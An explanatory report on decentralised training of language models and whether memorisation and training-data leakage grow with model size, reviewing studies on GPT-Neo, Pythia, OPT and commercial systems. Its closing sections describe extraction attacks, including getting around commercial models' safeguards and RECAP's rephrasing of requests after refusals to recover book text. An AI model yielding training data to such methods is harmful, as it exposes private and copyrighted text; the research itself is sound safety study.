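# Do security and privacy risks grow with the size of models trained in decentralised networks?

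## How do independent computers train one large model, and what changes as the model grows?

Decentralised training means training one AI model on computers that belong to independent parties and communicate over ordinary internet connections. Usually, a single company owns thousands of processors, houses them in a data centre and connects them with a fast private network. Pooling computers appeals to groups that cannot afford a data centre. Decentralised projects started from a tiny base, but Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that the computation behind them has grown by a factor of 600,000 since 2020.

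Pooling computers also means that no single owner can vouch for every machine. This raises three concerns about the large language models (the text-predicting systems behind chatbots) trained this way. A finished model may repeat private passages from its training text, someone may plant harmful behaviour in it during training, and outsiders may struggle to confirm that each participant did the calculations it claimed. All three could plausibly worsen with size, though for different reasons, because larger models usually involve more data, more powerful hardware and longer chains of computation.

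### Parameters, tokens and gradients

A language model is a long formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. Given some text, it calculates a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). A model's size is its number of parameters, not the amount of text it trains on. The parameters are arranged in layers that process the text one after another, and the numbers each layer passes to the next are called activations.

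To train the model, a computer runs a batch of real text through it and measures how much probability the model gave to the tokens that actually came next. From the error, called the loss, the computer works out a gradient, which has one number for each parameter showing how much, and in which direction, a small change in that parameter would change the loss. An update rule called the optimiser then shifts every parameter slightly to lower the loss, which completes one step. Pretraining repeats this step, about 200,000 times in a large run, on general text mostly from the web. A much shorter stage, post-training, then adapts the model to follow instructions, using either worked examples or rewards for good answers.

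### Two ways to divide the work

In data parallelism, each peer (a participant with one or more GPUs, the processors that do nearly all AI training) holds a complete copy of the model and trains it on different text. In a data centre, the peers combine their results at every step. Over the internet, the gradients are too large to send that often, because a gradient has as many numbers as the model has parameters. Assuming a consumer upload speed of 60 megabits a second, Epoch AI calculates that peers exchanging uncompressed gradients within ten minutes can train a model of at most about 600 million parameters. Training a model with 671 billion parameters, the size of DeepSeek's V3, would take about 5,000 years.

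Developers get around this by sending updates less often and sending less data each time. DiLoCo, a 2023 method from Arthur Douillard and colleagues, lets each peer take many training steps alone before it reports back. In their experiments, peers took up to 500 steps between reports with only a small loss of quality. The loss grows with the number of peers. By Epoch AI's reading of later experiments, going from one peer to eight has about the same effect as dividing the training computation by 1.5.

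Pipeline parallelism divides the model, rather than the data, among peers. Each peer holds a few consecutive layers, receives activations from the previous peer, and sends its own to the next. Gradients travel back along the same chain. No peer can finish a step alone, so peers must communicate at every step. Doubling the width of the layers doubles the activations sent over the network but quadruples the computation inside each peer, so network delays take up a smaller share of the time. Max Ryabinin and colleagues pointed out this square-cube law in their 2023 work on SWARM.

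The choice between the two methods determines whether someone with one modest computer can help train a large model. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) note in *Pretraining A Large Language Model using Distributed GPUs* that the recent decentralised methods which save communication still make each node train the entire model. In a pipeline, a gaming card can contribute to a model many times larger than it could hold, as long as enough other cards hold the rest.

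### One round of Covenant-72B

The clearest worked example is a data-parallel run of 72.7 billion parameters. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, reported it in March 2026 and call it the largest collaborative run over the internet to date. It was permissionless, that is, open to anyone without a list of approved participants, and it used Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays contributors in its own currency. A round went like this:

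1. Every peer starts from the same shared model and takes 30 training steps on its assigned text. Each step covers 192 sequences of 2,048 tokens, so a peer gets through nearly 12 million tokens in a round. The run allows 20 minutes for this.
2. The peer subtracts its altered copy from the shared model it began with. The difference is the pseudo-gradient, which has one number per parameter and replaces the thirty separate gradients.
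3. The peer compresses the pseudo-gradient. It cuts it into blocks of 4,096 numbers, keeps the 64 largest in each block and rounds those to 2 bits. It stores whatever it left out and adds 95% of that remainder to the next round's pseudo-gradient, so small changes arrive late instead of vanishing.
4. The peer uploads the result to online storage, in a place visible to all the participants.
5. A validator, the party that scores what peers submit, selects at most 20 submissions.
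6. Every peer downloads the selected submissions, rescales them against their median size, averages them and subtracts the average from the shared model. All peers now hold the same new model.

In symbols, with θ for the shared parameters, Δ̂ᵣ for the compressed pseudo-gradient of peer *r*, and *R* selected peers:

θ_new = θ − α · (Δ̂₁ + … + Δ̂_R) / R

The factor α was 1 for most of the run; Lidin and colleagues cut it to 0.65 when progress stalled late on.

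With the settings in step 3, compression shrinks an upload by a factor of a little over 146. A block of 4,096 ordinary 32-bit numbers takes 131,072 bits. The 64 numbers that are kept take 14 bits each, 2 for the value and 12 for its position, or 896 bits in total. An upload of about 291 gigabytes therefore shrinks to about 2 gigabytes. Because a peer uploads only once every 30 steps, total traffic is some 4,400 times lower than if it sent uncompressed gradients at every step.

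Lidin and colleagues report 70 seconds of communication per round, on links of at most 500 megabits a second for downloads and 110 for uploads. Those speeds look too low for the other figures, because a 2-gigabyte file would take over two minutes to upload and twenty such files would take over ten minutes to download. The figures would fit if the speeds were in megabytes a second, in which case the peers probably had much faster connections than a household's.

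Each peer needed at least eight Nvidia B200s, which are data-centre GPUs, so BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) is misleading when it describes anonymous miners on home internet connections. Counts of the participants vary because they measure different things. On average, 24.4 peers were submitting work at any one time. The validator admitted no more than 20 to a round, which left a few in reserve, and an average of 16.9 contributed to each round. At least 70 different peers contributed over the whole run. The true number could be higher, because Lidin and colleagues counted blockchain identities, and an identity can change hands.

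### The runs so far

Earlier large runs admitted only approved participants. The company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1 with at most 14 peers. Nous Research trained Consilience on its Psyche network, which coordinates peers through the Solana blockchain (Nous Research, *Democratizing AI*). The first three rows below use figures from Lidin and colleagues, and the last uses figures from Pluralis' *What is Agora?*, which describes the company's pipeline-parallel system.

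| Run | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Date | Participation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 100 | 2024 | Approved peers only |
| Psyche Consilience (first run) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 30 | 2025 | Approved peers only |
| Covenant-72B | 72.7 billion | 1.1 trillion | 15 | March 2026 (report) | Open |
| Pluralis-13B | 13 billion | 62.4 billion | 5 | September 2026 | Open to contributors |

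Pluralis describes its 13-billion run as a systems test, and the token count supports that description. Its earlier runs are better evidence of who takes part. Pluralis trained a model of 7.5 billion parameters over the internet on more than 1,700 consumer-grade GPUs. Fair Observer's *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the company ran one of 8 billion across thousands of mixed GPUs. However, a snapshot of Pluralis's dashboard for the 8-billion run attributes 92% of the computing power to the company itself and 8% to contributors, so a run that is open to strangers can still depend mostly on one owner.

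Two companies claim models larger than Covenant-72B. According to MPost's *0G Labs Reports 107B Decentralized AI Breakthrough* (2026), the blockchain firm 0G Labs trained the 107-billion-parameter DiLoCoX-107B in July 2025, which would also make it earlier than Covenant-72B. 0G Labs developed the training technology with China Mobile, but a partnership between one firm and one telecoms operator is weak evidence that the machines had independent owners. In March 2026, 0G Labs was retraining the model in public and had not yet released its weights. Macrocosmos AI's *Orion-100B* announces pretraining at the hundred-billion scale on Bittensor. Both claims come from the developers themselves, so neither is a safe basis for conclusions about risk in a network of strangers.

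The most ambitious plan has so far produced a much smaller model than promised. After Covenant AI left Bittensor in April 2026, BlockEden.xyz, a vendor's blog, reported that the remaining community would train a trillion-parameter model in about four weeks under the name Teutonic. TAO Daily, a community site, recorded that Bittensor's founder, who goes by Const, made the same promise on the chat service Discord. The starting model, on 13 April, had 0.9 billion parameters, and by August the project had produced dendriteholdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*, which has 8.6 billion. For 70 days miners trained complete models on their own, without data or pipeline parallelism, and a new model replaced the current best whenever it predicted text measurably better. The developers report higher average benchmark scores than Covenant-72B's, but nobody has independently reproduced them, and the 12 datasets are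 unnamed. According to greyAll's *Teutonic-II 110B Genesis*, a user's copy of the model's description, the successor was to have about 110 billion parameters, which were still random numbers. The parameters of CrowdGPT's *Crowd-v1*, a 658-million-parameter model that its maker released in 2026 for volunteers to train, are also still random.

Epoch AI estimated that the largest decentralised training runs used between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ arithmetic operations, about a thousand times fewer than the largest models of December 2025, such as xAI's Grok 4. Covenant-72B was finished after that comparison but falls within the same range. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, which gives Covenant-72B about 4.8 × 10²³. Epoch AI also estimated that the computation used in frontier training was growing about fivefold a year. If that pace held, the gap had reached several thousandfold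 by October 2026. Decentralised projects had been growing faster, at about twentyfold a year, but Epoch AI doubts that they will catch up this decade. The models whose risks matter most commercially therefore took far more computation to train than any model trained by a network of strangers.

### Four quantities that rise together

Larger models are usually trained on more tokens, following a rule of thumb named after Chinchilla, a model that Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained in 2022. They studied how best to split a fixed amount of computation between a bigger model and more text, and concluded that the two should grow in proportion, at about 20 tokens per parameter. By that rule, a 10-billion-parameter model needs 200 billion tokens and a 72.7-billion-parameter model needs about 1.45 trillion. Training a model with *N* parameters on 20*N* tokens takes about 6 × *N* × 20*N*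 = 120*N*² operations, so doubling the model's size quadruples the computation.

Developers depart from the rule when they have reason to, and the decentralised runs in the table depart from it a lot. INTELLECT-1, Consilience and Covenant-72B span a sevenfold range in size and were trained on nearly the same number of tokens, but comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of size because their data, optimisers and training quality also differ. Consilience has four times the parameters of INTELLECT-1 but scored lower on all seven benchmarks that Lidin and colleagues ran. Experiments that vary only size have to come from elsewhere, mostly from ordinary data-centre training.

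Larger models need more memory to train. Wojdyla (2026), in *Expert parallelism at hero scale*, counts 16 bytes per parameter in a common setup: 2 for the parameter, 2 for its gradient, 4 for a high-precision copy and 8 for the optimiser's records. A B200 GPU holds 185 gibibytes, so Covenant-72B's training state fills almost six of them before any activations, which is consistent with the minimum of eight per peer. At a trillion parameters, the state alone would fill 81 GPUs, or eleven eight-GPU servers for each peer. Under data parallelism, fewer people can therefore join as the model grows, and fewer can check a peer's work by repeating it.

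Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only a small part of the network. Wojdyla's model has 535 billion parameters but uses about 23 billion per token. Memory use depends on the total number of parameters, while computation depends on the number used per token, so the total is a poor guide to the computation needed to run such a model.

The last quantity is the length of the chain of layers and peers that a computation passes through. The number of layers grows slowly. Crowd-v1 has 24, Teutonic-I has 32 and Covenant-72B has 80, so depth rose little more than threefold while parameters rose 110-fold. Most of the growth went into width. The number of peers in the chain depends on the training method. Under data parallelism it stays at one however large the model gets. Under pipeline parallelism it rises as the model outgrows what each peer can hold, so peers can keep small computers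 but must trust more strangers in each step. Macrocosmos AI planned five stages for a model of 15 billion parameters when it launched on Bittensor in June 2025. A year later, according to TAO Daily's *128 Strangers, 5 Minutes, 5 TAO, One Model*, Const split a model of only 3 billion parameters across 128 machines, each with a different owner.

### Four possible attackers

Who could exploit any of this depends on what each party can see and change.

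- An author of web text needs no GPU and never joins the network. Anyone whose pages a web crawl collects can put words into the training data. Covenant-72B trained on about 1.09 trillion tokens of web text before a brief final phase on selected material.
- A peer can send whatever it likes as its update. Under data parallelism it also holds the whole model and, in a system like Covenant's, can read every other peer's upload. Under pipeline parallelism it holds a few layers and receives the activations that other people's machines produced.
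- The coordinator or validator chooses which submissions count, and may also decide who trains on which text. Participants have to assume that it does so honestly.
- A stranger who has only the finished model took no part in the training and can do no more than run or inspect the result. Lidin and colleagues published intermediate versions of Covenant-72B as well as the last one, so this stranger can compare the model at several ages.

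The web author and the stranger threaten a company's model in the same way as a pooled one, and research on ordinary training applies to them with little adjustment. Decentralised training adds two threats, the hostile peer and a coordinator whom the participants have no contract with and no particular reason to trust.

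## Do larger models memorise more of their training data?

Training text is the main thing that someone with only the finished model can extract from it. Every language model has to retain something from its training text, but this becomes a problem when the model can repeat a passage word for word and the passage contains someone's address or a chapter of a copyrighted book. Researchers define memorisation in two main ways, and the effect of model size depends partly on the definition.

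### Reciting a passage and depending on it

Extractable memorisation is a model's ability to continue a training passage word for word when given its beginning. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) defines a string *s* as extractable with *k* tokens of context if *k* tokens, *p*, come directly before *s* in the training data, and the model produces *s* when prompted with *p* using greedy decoding. Greedy decoding means taking the most probable token at every step. For example, suppose the training data contain the sentence "My phone number is 555-6789". If the model continues "My phone number is" with "555-6789", the number is extractable with four words of context.

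Anyone who has both the model and its training text can measure memorisation directly. They give the model the first part of a passage and compare its continuation with the rest, token by token.

The weakness of this test is that a model can sometimes complete a passage it never trained on. Any competent model will continue a list of consecutive numbers. Counterfactual memorisation removes such cases by comparing models that trained on a passage with models that did not. Chiyuan Zhang, Daphne Ippolito and colleagues introduced it in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021). For a passage *x*:

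mem(x) = (average accuracy on x of models trained with x) − (average accuracy on x of models trained without x)

Suppose ten models trained on data that includes a passage predict 90% of its tokens correctly, and ten trained without the passage predict 30%. The passage scores 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. A list of consecutive numbers might score 0.95 − 0.94 = 0.01, even though all twenty models can recite it.

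Measuring counterfactual memorisation requires training many models. According to the survey *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024), Chiyuan Zhang's group trained 400, each on a different subset of the data, and grouped them by whether their subset contained a given passage. The passages with the highest scores were mostly unconventional: text in capitals, tables, bullet lists and multilingual text. The models were orders of magnitude smaller than GPT-3, and the group suspected that larger ones would yield more interesting examples but did not test this. No one will train hundreds of copies of a model with tens of billions of parameters to measure this kind of memorisation, so the evidence on size is almost entirely about extractable memorisation.

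### The 2022 measurements

Carlini and colleagues worked mainly with GPT-Neo, a family of four models with 125 million, 1.3 billion, 2.7 billion and 6 billion parameters. All four were trained on the Pile, a public collection of 825 gigabytes of books, web pages and code, so their training text differed very little. They gave each model the beginning of a training passage and counted a success only if the next 50 tokens, about 25 words, matched exactly.

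They built a sample that gives each level of repetition equal weight, because passages that occur hundreds of times make up a tiny part of the collection and they would have learned little about repeated text from a purely random sample. For every length from 50 to 500 tokens, and for each band of repetition (such as 6 to 8 copies, or 724 to 861), they took 1,000 passages, about 500,000 in total.

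On this sample, the extractable share rose in an almost perfectly straight line against the logarithm of model size:

share(N) ≈ share(N₀) + 19 × log₁₀(N / N₀) percentage points

Here *N* and *N₀* are two model sizes. Ten times the parameters added 19 percentage points, so each doubling added a little under 6. The model with 1.3 billion parameters completed about 40% of the passages.

Larger models also predict unfamiliar text better, and that alone could have produced the rise. To rule this out, Carlini and colleagues gave the same prompts to the GPT-2 models, which are similar in size to GPT-Neo but were trained on a different web collection. GPT-2 completed about 6% of the passages, and larger versions did no better than smaller ones. Most of the passages it completed were number sequences, repeated tokens and common phrases. The rise in GPT-Neo therefore came from training on the Pile.

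The percentages themselves are a poor guide to an ordinary training set, because the researchers loaded the sample with repeated text. They also drew 1,000-token passages uniformly at random and tested whether models could reproduce the last 50 tokens. The 6-billion-parameter model succeeded 7% of the time and the 125-million-parameter model 4% of the time, so a model 48 times larger had slightly less than double the rate. GPT-2's largest version managed 2%. From the gap between GPT-2 and the 6-billion-parameter model, Carlini and colleagues concluded that at least 1% of the Pile is extractable from the latter because it trained on that data.

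### Repetition, prompt length and deduplication

The same experiments separate two other effects from that of size, the first being the number of times a passage appears in the training data. Carlini and colleagues compared groups of passages that occur between 2 and 900 times and found that memorisation also rises log-linearly with the number of copies. The models rarely reproduced passages with only a few copies and often reproduced those with hundreds.

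Prompt length also has a large effect. The 6-billion-parameter model completed 33% of the loaded sample with 50 tokens of context and 65% with 450 tokens. By the size formula above, the number of parameters would have to increase about fiftyfold to produce the same gain. A longer prompt only reveals text that was already recoverable, so a low rate on short prompts is weak evidence that a model has memorised little. However, an attacker usually doesn't know the exact words that came before the text they want.

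The exact-match rule also misses some recitation. For passages with 100 copies in the training data, 15.8% of the model's outputs matched the expected continuation, but 32.6% appeared somewhere in that data.

If copies drive memorisation, removing them, which developers call deduplication, should reduce it. Carlini and colleagues examined three models of 1.5 billion parameters that an earlier team had trained on C4, a large collection of web pages. One was trained on the original text and two on versions with duplicates removed in different ways. For passages with fewer than 35 copies, the model trained without exact duplicates recited 1.2%, against 3.6% for the model trained on the original text. The benefit disappeared above about 100 copies, probably because any practical method of finding duplicates misses some near-copies, so a passage with hundreds of copies in the original text still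 has many left. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs*, a 2025 survey by Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, cites a larger effect from the team that trained these models, with training on the original text producing ten times as many memorised tokens as training on deduplicated text.

T5 models learn to fill gaps in a text instead of continuing it. Larger T5 models also memorised more, across sizes from 77 million to 11 billion parameters, but T5 models memorised much less overall than GPT-Neo models. A T5 model with 3 billion parameters recited 3.5% of passages with 100 copies in the training data, while the GPT-Neo model with 2.7 billion recited 53.6%.

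Larger models also memorised more in Meta's OPT family, but the effect was far weaker. OPT's developers had deduplicated its training text, which overlaps with the Pile but is not identical to it. The OPT model with 66 billion parameters recited a smaller share of the Pile passages than the GPT-Neo model with 125 million, whereas extrapolating the GPT-Neo trend to 66 billion parameters would have predicted about 72%. Carlini and colleagues could not tell whether careful data preparation had suppressed memorisation or whether OPT had memorised other text. Either way, size predicts memorisation well within a family trained on one collection, but badly across families.

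### Can a small model warn about a large one?

A team planning an expensive training run would like to train a small model first, see which sensitive passages it memorises and remove them from the data. In *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models*, Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues (2023) tested this approach on Pythia, a family of models ranging from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same text in the same order. This is a stricter control than GPT-Neo offers, because the GPT-Neo models' training data differ slightly. They prompted each model with 32 tokens from a training sequence and counted the sequence as memorised if the model's next 32 tokens all matched it.

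Biderman and colleagues used each smaller model to predict which sequences the 12-billion-parameter model would memorise, and measured the predictions by precision and recall. Precision is the share of the sequences memorised by the small model that the large model also memorised. Recall is the share of the sequences memorised by the large model that the small model also memorised. Dividing recall by precision gives the number of sequences the small model memorised for each one the large model memorised, which the paper does not report.

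| Parameters | Precision | Recall | Sequences memorised, relative to the 12-billion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 95.6% | 19.7% | 0.21 |
| 160 million | 94.8% | 28.9% | 0.30 |
| 410 million | 94.0% | 40.1% | 0.43 |
| 1.0 billion | 93.1% | 51.2% | 0.55 |
| 1.4 billion | 92.6% | 55.4% | 0.60 |
| 2.8 billion | 90.9% | 65.8% | 0.72 |
| 6.9 billion | 88.4% | 79.5% | 0.90 |

On exactly the same text, the largest model memorised nearly five times as many sequences as the smallest. The increase was close to log-linear, and somewhat steeper among the larger models.

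A large model will almost certainly memorise whatever a small model memorises. But the 1.4-billion-parameter model did not memorise 45% of what the 12-billion-parameter model did, so a large model may still memorise a passage that a small pilot model did not.

Checking the large model partway through training was not much better. After about a sixth of the training data, the 12-billion-parameter model had memorised only half of the early sequences it would eventually recite. After 86%, the figure was 92%. (These numbers correct an analysis error that made recall look much higher in an earlier draft.) Checking an early version of a model for leaks, as outsiders can with Covenant-72B's published intermediate versions, would probably miss a good part of what the final version can recite.

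A more recent and much smaller study, *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (Von Arx and Dieudonné, workshop paper, May 2026), compares models of 1 billion and 3 billion parameters trained on the same 103 billion or so tokens. About 95% of the tokens were web text, and the rest were excerpts from Project Gutenberg, a library of old books, each appearing between 1 and 128 times. The researchers set the number of copies themselves and first removed excerpts that a model trained only on the web text already predicted too well, so they could be fairly sure that any recall came from the copies they had included.

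The 3-billion-parameter model, trained in the ordinary left-to-right way, gave a probability of at least 0.1% to the exact next 32 tokens in 3,279 of some 337,000 tests, or about 1%. The smaller model did so too rarely for a stable comparison, so Von Arx and Dieudonné used a looser measure of overlap, by which it also memorised less. This agrees with the earlier work, but it does not show how fast memorisation rises with model size, because the study compared only two sizes and had no usable count of exact matches for one of them.

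### Memorised, or merely likely?

Extractable text includes text that the model could have guessed. If that part grows with size, the rising curves overstate how much larger models leak. Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization in Large Language Models*, proposed a way to separate the two without training any new models. Take a passage made of a beginning *p* and a continuation *s*. It counts as prior-aware memorised if it passes two tests:

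P(s | p) > m  and  P(s | p) / P(s) > n

P(s | p) is the probability that the model produces *s* after *p*. P(s) is the probability that it produces *s* after an arbitrary piece of training text, which Tiwari and colleagues estimated by averaging over 5,000 randomly chosen beginnings. The person running the test sets the thresholds *m* and *n*. The first condition selects text that could leak, and the second keeps it only if *p* makes *s* much more likely than usual.

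Two of their examples show the difference. "Leon Jaworski" is an easy continuation after "special prosecutor", because the Watergate prosecutor's name is common in web text, and it scored a ratio of 3.0. A phrase about "misguided members of the Autonomie Club" scored 3,358.

Tiwari and colleagues compared the ratio with counterfactual memorisation on 50 passages, retraining a small GPT-2 model (124 million parameters) without each passage in turn. The two measures correlated at 0.71, which is enough to rank passages roughly. But a test on 50 passages and a model this small is weak evidence that the ratio works for models a hundred times larger.

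They then ran the test on OPT models from 125 million to 13 billion parameters and on Llama models from 3 billion to 13 billion. The number of extractable passages rose with model size, as in the earlier studies. The number of prior-aware memorised passages also rose, but generally more slowly, so the proportion of extractable passages that passed the stricter test fell. In the largest models, between 55% and 90% of the extractable passages failed it, and four-token names of people, places and organisations failed most often. Even in a set of passages that each occur only once in the Pile, about 40% were statistically common.

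The evidence for the falling proportion is weaker than the evidence for the rising counts. Tiwari and colleagues set the threshold *n* separately for each model, using text that models find easy to predict, and acknowledge that this does not guarantee a fixed rate of false positives. Smaller models also spread their probabilities more evenly, which compresses the ratio and makes memorised text harder to distinguish from common text. The measuring method could therefore explain part of the decline. The ratio may also understate the risk from text with many copies, because repetition raises P(s) as well as P(s | p).

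Even so, the distinction matters for privacy, because a model that completes a famous name has revealed nothing about its training data. Larger models still memorise more passages under the stricter test, so the risk grows with size, but more slowly than the extraction figures do.

### When the text grows along with the model

All the comparisons so far kept the training text the same, or nearly the same, while the model grew. That isolates the effect of size, but under the Chinchilla rule a model ten times larger trains on ten times as much text. Of these studies, only Morris and colleagues' also varied the amount of text. None of them tested a model trained by a decentralised network.

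Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured memorisation in bits. A compression program that uses a model's predictions needs fewer bits to store text that the model predicts well, and the saving shows how much information the model holds about that text. With ordinary prose, much of the saving comes from general knowledge of the language, so Morris and colleagues started with random strings, which such knowledge does not help predict. Each string had 64 tokens, each drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token therefore carries log₂ 2,048 = 11 bits, and a string carries 704.

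The researchers trained small GPT-2-style models on increasingly large sets of random strings. The models memorised small sets completely, but beyond a certain set size the total number of memorised bits stopped rising. This limit, the model's capacity, grew in proportion to its number of parameters, at about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with a million parameters could memorise roughly 5,100 of the strings.

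The paper's table supports 3.6 bits per parameter as an approximate figure. Across its 16 model shapes, training with 16-bit numbers gave an average of 3.51 bits per parameter, ranging from 2.86 to 3.94. Training with 32-bit numbers raised the average only to 3.83, so most of the added precision did not store more data. One sentence in the paper gives a total of about 3.6 million bits for a model with 8 million parameters, which would be less than half a bit per parameter. This contradicts the table and is probably an error in the exponent.

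It is less clear whether the figure applies to large models. The models tested had at most 20 million parameters, about 3,600 times fewer than Covenant-72B. They also trained for a million steps on 2,048 strings at a time, so even with a set of four million strings, each was used about 500 times. Pretraining typically uses each passage once, unless the data contain copies. Morris and colleagues call their figure a lower bound on what the parameters can hold, because training may not find the values that store the most. But it probably overestimates how much a model memorises from one pass over web text.

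With that caution, the capacity available for each training token is simple to work out. For a model with *N* parameters and *T* training tokens:

capacity per token = 3.6 × N / T

Under the Chinchilla rule, the number of training tokens is 20 times the number of parameters (*T* = 20*N*), so a model of any size has a capacity of 3.6 / 20 = 0.18 bits per training token. Covenant-72B has a capacity of 3.6 × 72.7 billion, or about 262 billion bits (33 gigabytes). Divided among 1.1 trillion tokens, that is about 0.24 bits per token. Using 3.51 or 3.83 instead of 3.6 gives 0.23 or 0.25.

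The same calculation gives 0.036 for INTELLECT-1 and 0.12 for Consilience. The larger models had more capacity per token, as in the experiments with fixed text. Covenant-72B therefore probably memorised a larger share of its data than INTELLECT-1 did, unless INTELLECT-1's data contained more duplicates.

### Why a constant average can hide more recitation

Even at a constant 0.18 bits per token, a developer who scales up under the Chinchilla rule increases the total amount of memorised text. If a model memorises the same share of ten times as much text, it memorises ten times as many passages.

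The share memorised can also rise, because capacity does not spread evenly over the text. Suppose, as an invented example, that reciting a certain 50-token passage takes 100 bits beyond what general knowledge of the language supplies. If capacity were divided equally among tokens, at 0.18 bits each, one copy of the passage would get only 9 bits. But 100 copies would get 900 bits, and the model needs to store the passage only once. On these numbers, about 12 copies would be enough for the model to memorise it.

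If the parameters and the text both double, and the extra text comes from the same kinds of web pages, the average is still 0.18 bits per token. But a passage that had 6 copies now has about 12, which is enough for the model to reproduce it word for word. The larger model can therefore reproduce a larger number of distinct passages.

Unusual passages also take up more than an even share of a model's capacity. An ordinary English sentence takes few bits to store because the model can mostly predict it. A table of figures or a line in odd capitals takes many, and the model can lower its error on that text only by storing it more or less individually. As a larger model gets better at ordinary prose, it needs less capacity for individual ordinary sentences and has more left for the strange ones. The 400-model experiment fits this account, since its most memorised passages were the unconventional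 ones. *Beyond Frequency* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gives weaker support. It reports that about 79% of the memorised samples found in Pythia models had low redundancy, meaning that their tokens were hard to predict from one another. The test passages came from a set already known to be extractable, so the percentage may not hold for training text in general.

Better prediction also reduces the capacity needed for exact recall. If a passage needs 100 bits of its own in a small model and 60 in a large one, the same capacity can hold more passages, which is consistent with the falling proportion that Tiwari and colleagues reported. All this is plausible but not established, and Xiong and colleagues list why larger models memorise more among the field's open questions.

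An experiment by Morris and colleagues suggests that duplicated text accounts for most of the training data that can be extracted from models. They trained models on real web text cut into sequences of 64 tokens, after removing every duplicate. When the training set was very small, the models could complete all of it from prompts of 32 tokens. As the set grew, the rate fell until it matched the rate on 10,000 sequences that the models had never seen. With no duplicates and enough text for the model's size, the researchers could extract only text that a model could have guessed without training on it. For Covenant-72B, how thoroughly its developers removed duplicates may matter more than its 72.7 billion parameters.

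Morris and colleagues found a similar dependence on the amount of text in membership inference, which means deciding whether a given text was in the training data. Their test classifies a text as training data if the model's loss on it is low. They fitted a formula that predicts the test's success from the size of the dataset relative to the model's capacity, then checked it on larger models by choosing datasets that should produce scores of 0.55, 0.75 and 0.95, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. On a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the test scored 0.55, 0.71 and 0.96. For a fixed dataset, membership is therefore easier to infer from a larger model. If the dataset grows in proportion to the model, the formula predicts no change for the average passage, though repeated or unusual passages may still be easier to identify.

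## How much training data can be extracted, and does the amount rise with size?

A model can memorise a passage without anyone ever extracting it. How much leaks depends on what the attacker already knows, how many attempts they can make, and whether the developer has trained the model to refuse or added a filter. Researchers have run nearly all extraction experiments on models trained in ordinary data centres, but an attacker needs only the finished model, and anyone can download Covenant-72B, which was trained in a decentralised network.

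### One attempt or a million

Most of the memorisation figures so far came from greedy decoding, which gives the same output every time. If a model would produce a passage once in a hundred random attempts, a greedy test will usually miss it, but an attacker who keeps trying will not. Newer work therefore counts attempts. Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models*, give the formula. If one attempt produces the exact passage with probability *q*, the number of attempts needed to get it at least once with probability *P* is:

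n = log(1 − P) / log(1 − q)

A 90% chance of extracting a passage takes about 230 attempts if *q* = 1%, and about 230,000 if *q* = 0.001%. A company that sells access to its model can notice a customer who sends 230,000 similar queries, but someone who has downloaded a model can run them in private, limited only by their hardware.

### Whole books

Books make good test material because researchers have the exact text and can measure how much of it a model reproduces. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 200 books on 14 models whose parameters anyone can download. By their measure, most of the models had not memorised most of the books, either whole or in part. One exception was Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, which had memorised some books completely. Given the first few words of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's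 Stone*, it produced almost the whole book nearly word for word.

Llama 3.1 70B is close in size to Covenant-72B, which came out ten months after the test. The result shows how much a model of that size can memorise, but another of the same size might memorise far less. Memorisation varied by book as well as by model, which fits the evidence on repetition, since people copy and quote best-sellers all over the web.

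Commercial models are harder to test because the attacker can only send queries, and the developer has usually trained the model not to recite. Even so, in 2023 Milad Nasr and colleagues got around the safeguards of deployed commercial systems and extracted memorised training text at scale, as Luo and colleagues recount. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports tests on four commercial models from 2025. The longest near-verbatim block from the first Harry Potter book was 9,070 words for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 6,658 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 6,337 for Grok 3 and 821 for GPT-4.1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also reproduced a few other books almost whole, including *1984* and *Frankenstein*, but the tests extracted much less of most other books. For instance, they extracted about 3,700 words of *A Game of Thrones* from Grok 3, or 1.3% of the book.

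These differences are not evidence about the effect of size, because developers rarely publish the parameter counts of commercial models and each service has its own refusals and filters.

### Larger and smaller versions of GPT-4.1

*RECAP* (Duarte, Li and colleagues, 2025) makes a fairer comparison by testing OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and its smaller versions, mini and nano, which are different sizes but come from one developer. A program divides a book into scenes and summarises each one. The model being tested then tries to reproduce each scene from its summary and opening sentence. If it refuses, the program rephrases the request. Another model compares the attempt with the original and describes what is missing or wrong, without quoting the book, and the tested model tries again, up to five times.

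They scored the results with ROUGE-L, which measures the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order, with gaps allowed. It runs from 0 to 1. These are the scores for 15 books in the public domain:

| Method | GPT-4.1 nano | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening words only | 0.126 | 0.152 | 0.275 |
| Summary of the scene | 0.173 | 0.258 | 0.534 |
| Summary, rephrased after a refusal | 0.195 | 0.279 | 0.568 |
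| Full method, with feedback | 0.237 | 0.322 | 0.652 |

The larger model leaked more under every method. Any two English passages share some common words, so even a model that has memorised nothing scores above zero. The ratio between the scores therefore probably understates the gap.

Feedback could in principle leak the book into the answer. Duarte and colleagues tested this on five books published after the models' training data ended, and recovered at most one 40-token passage per book from each model. For books the models could have seen, the count reached the thousands.

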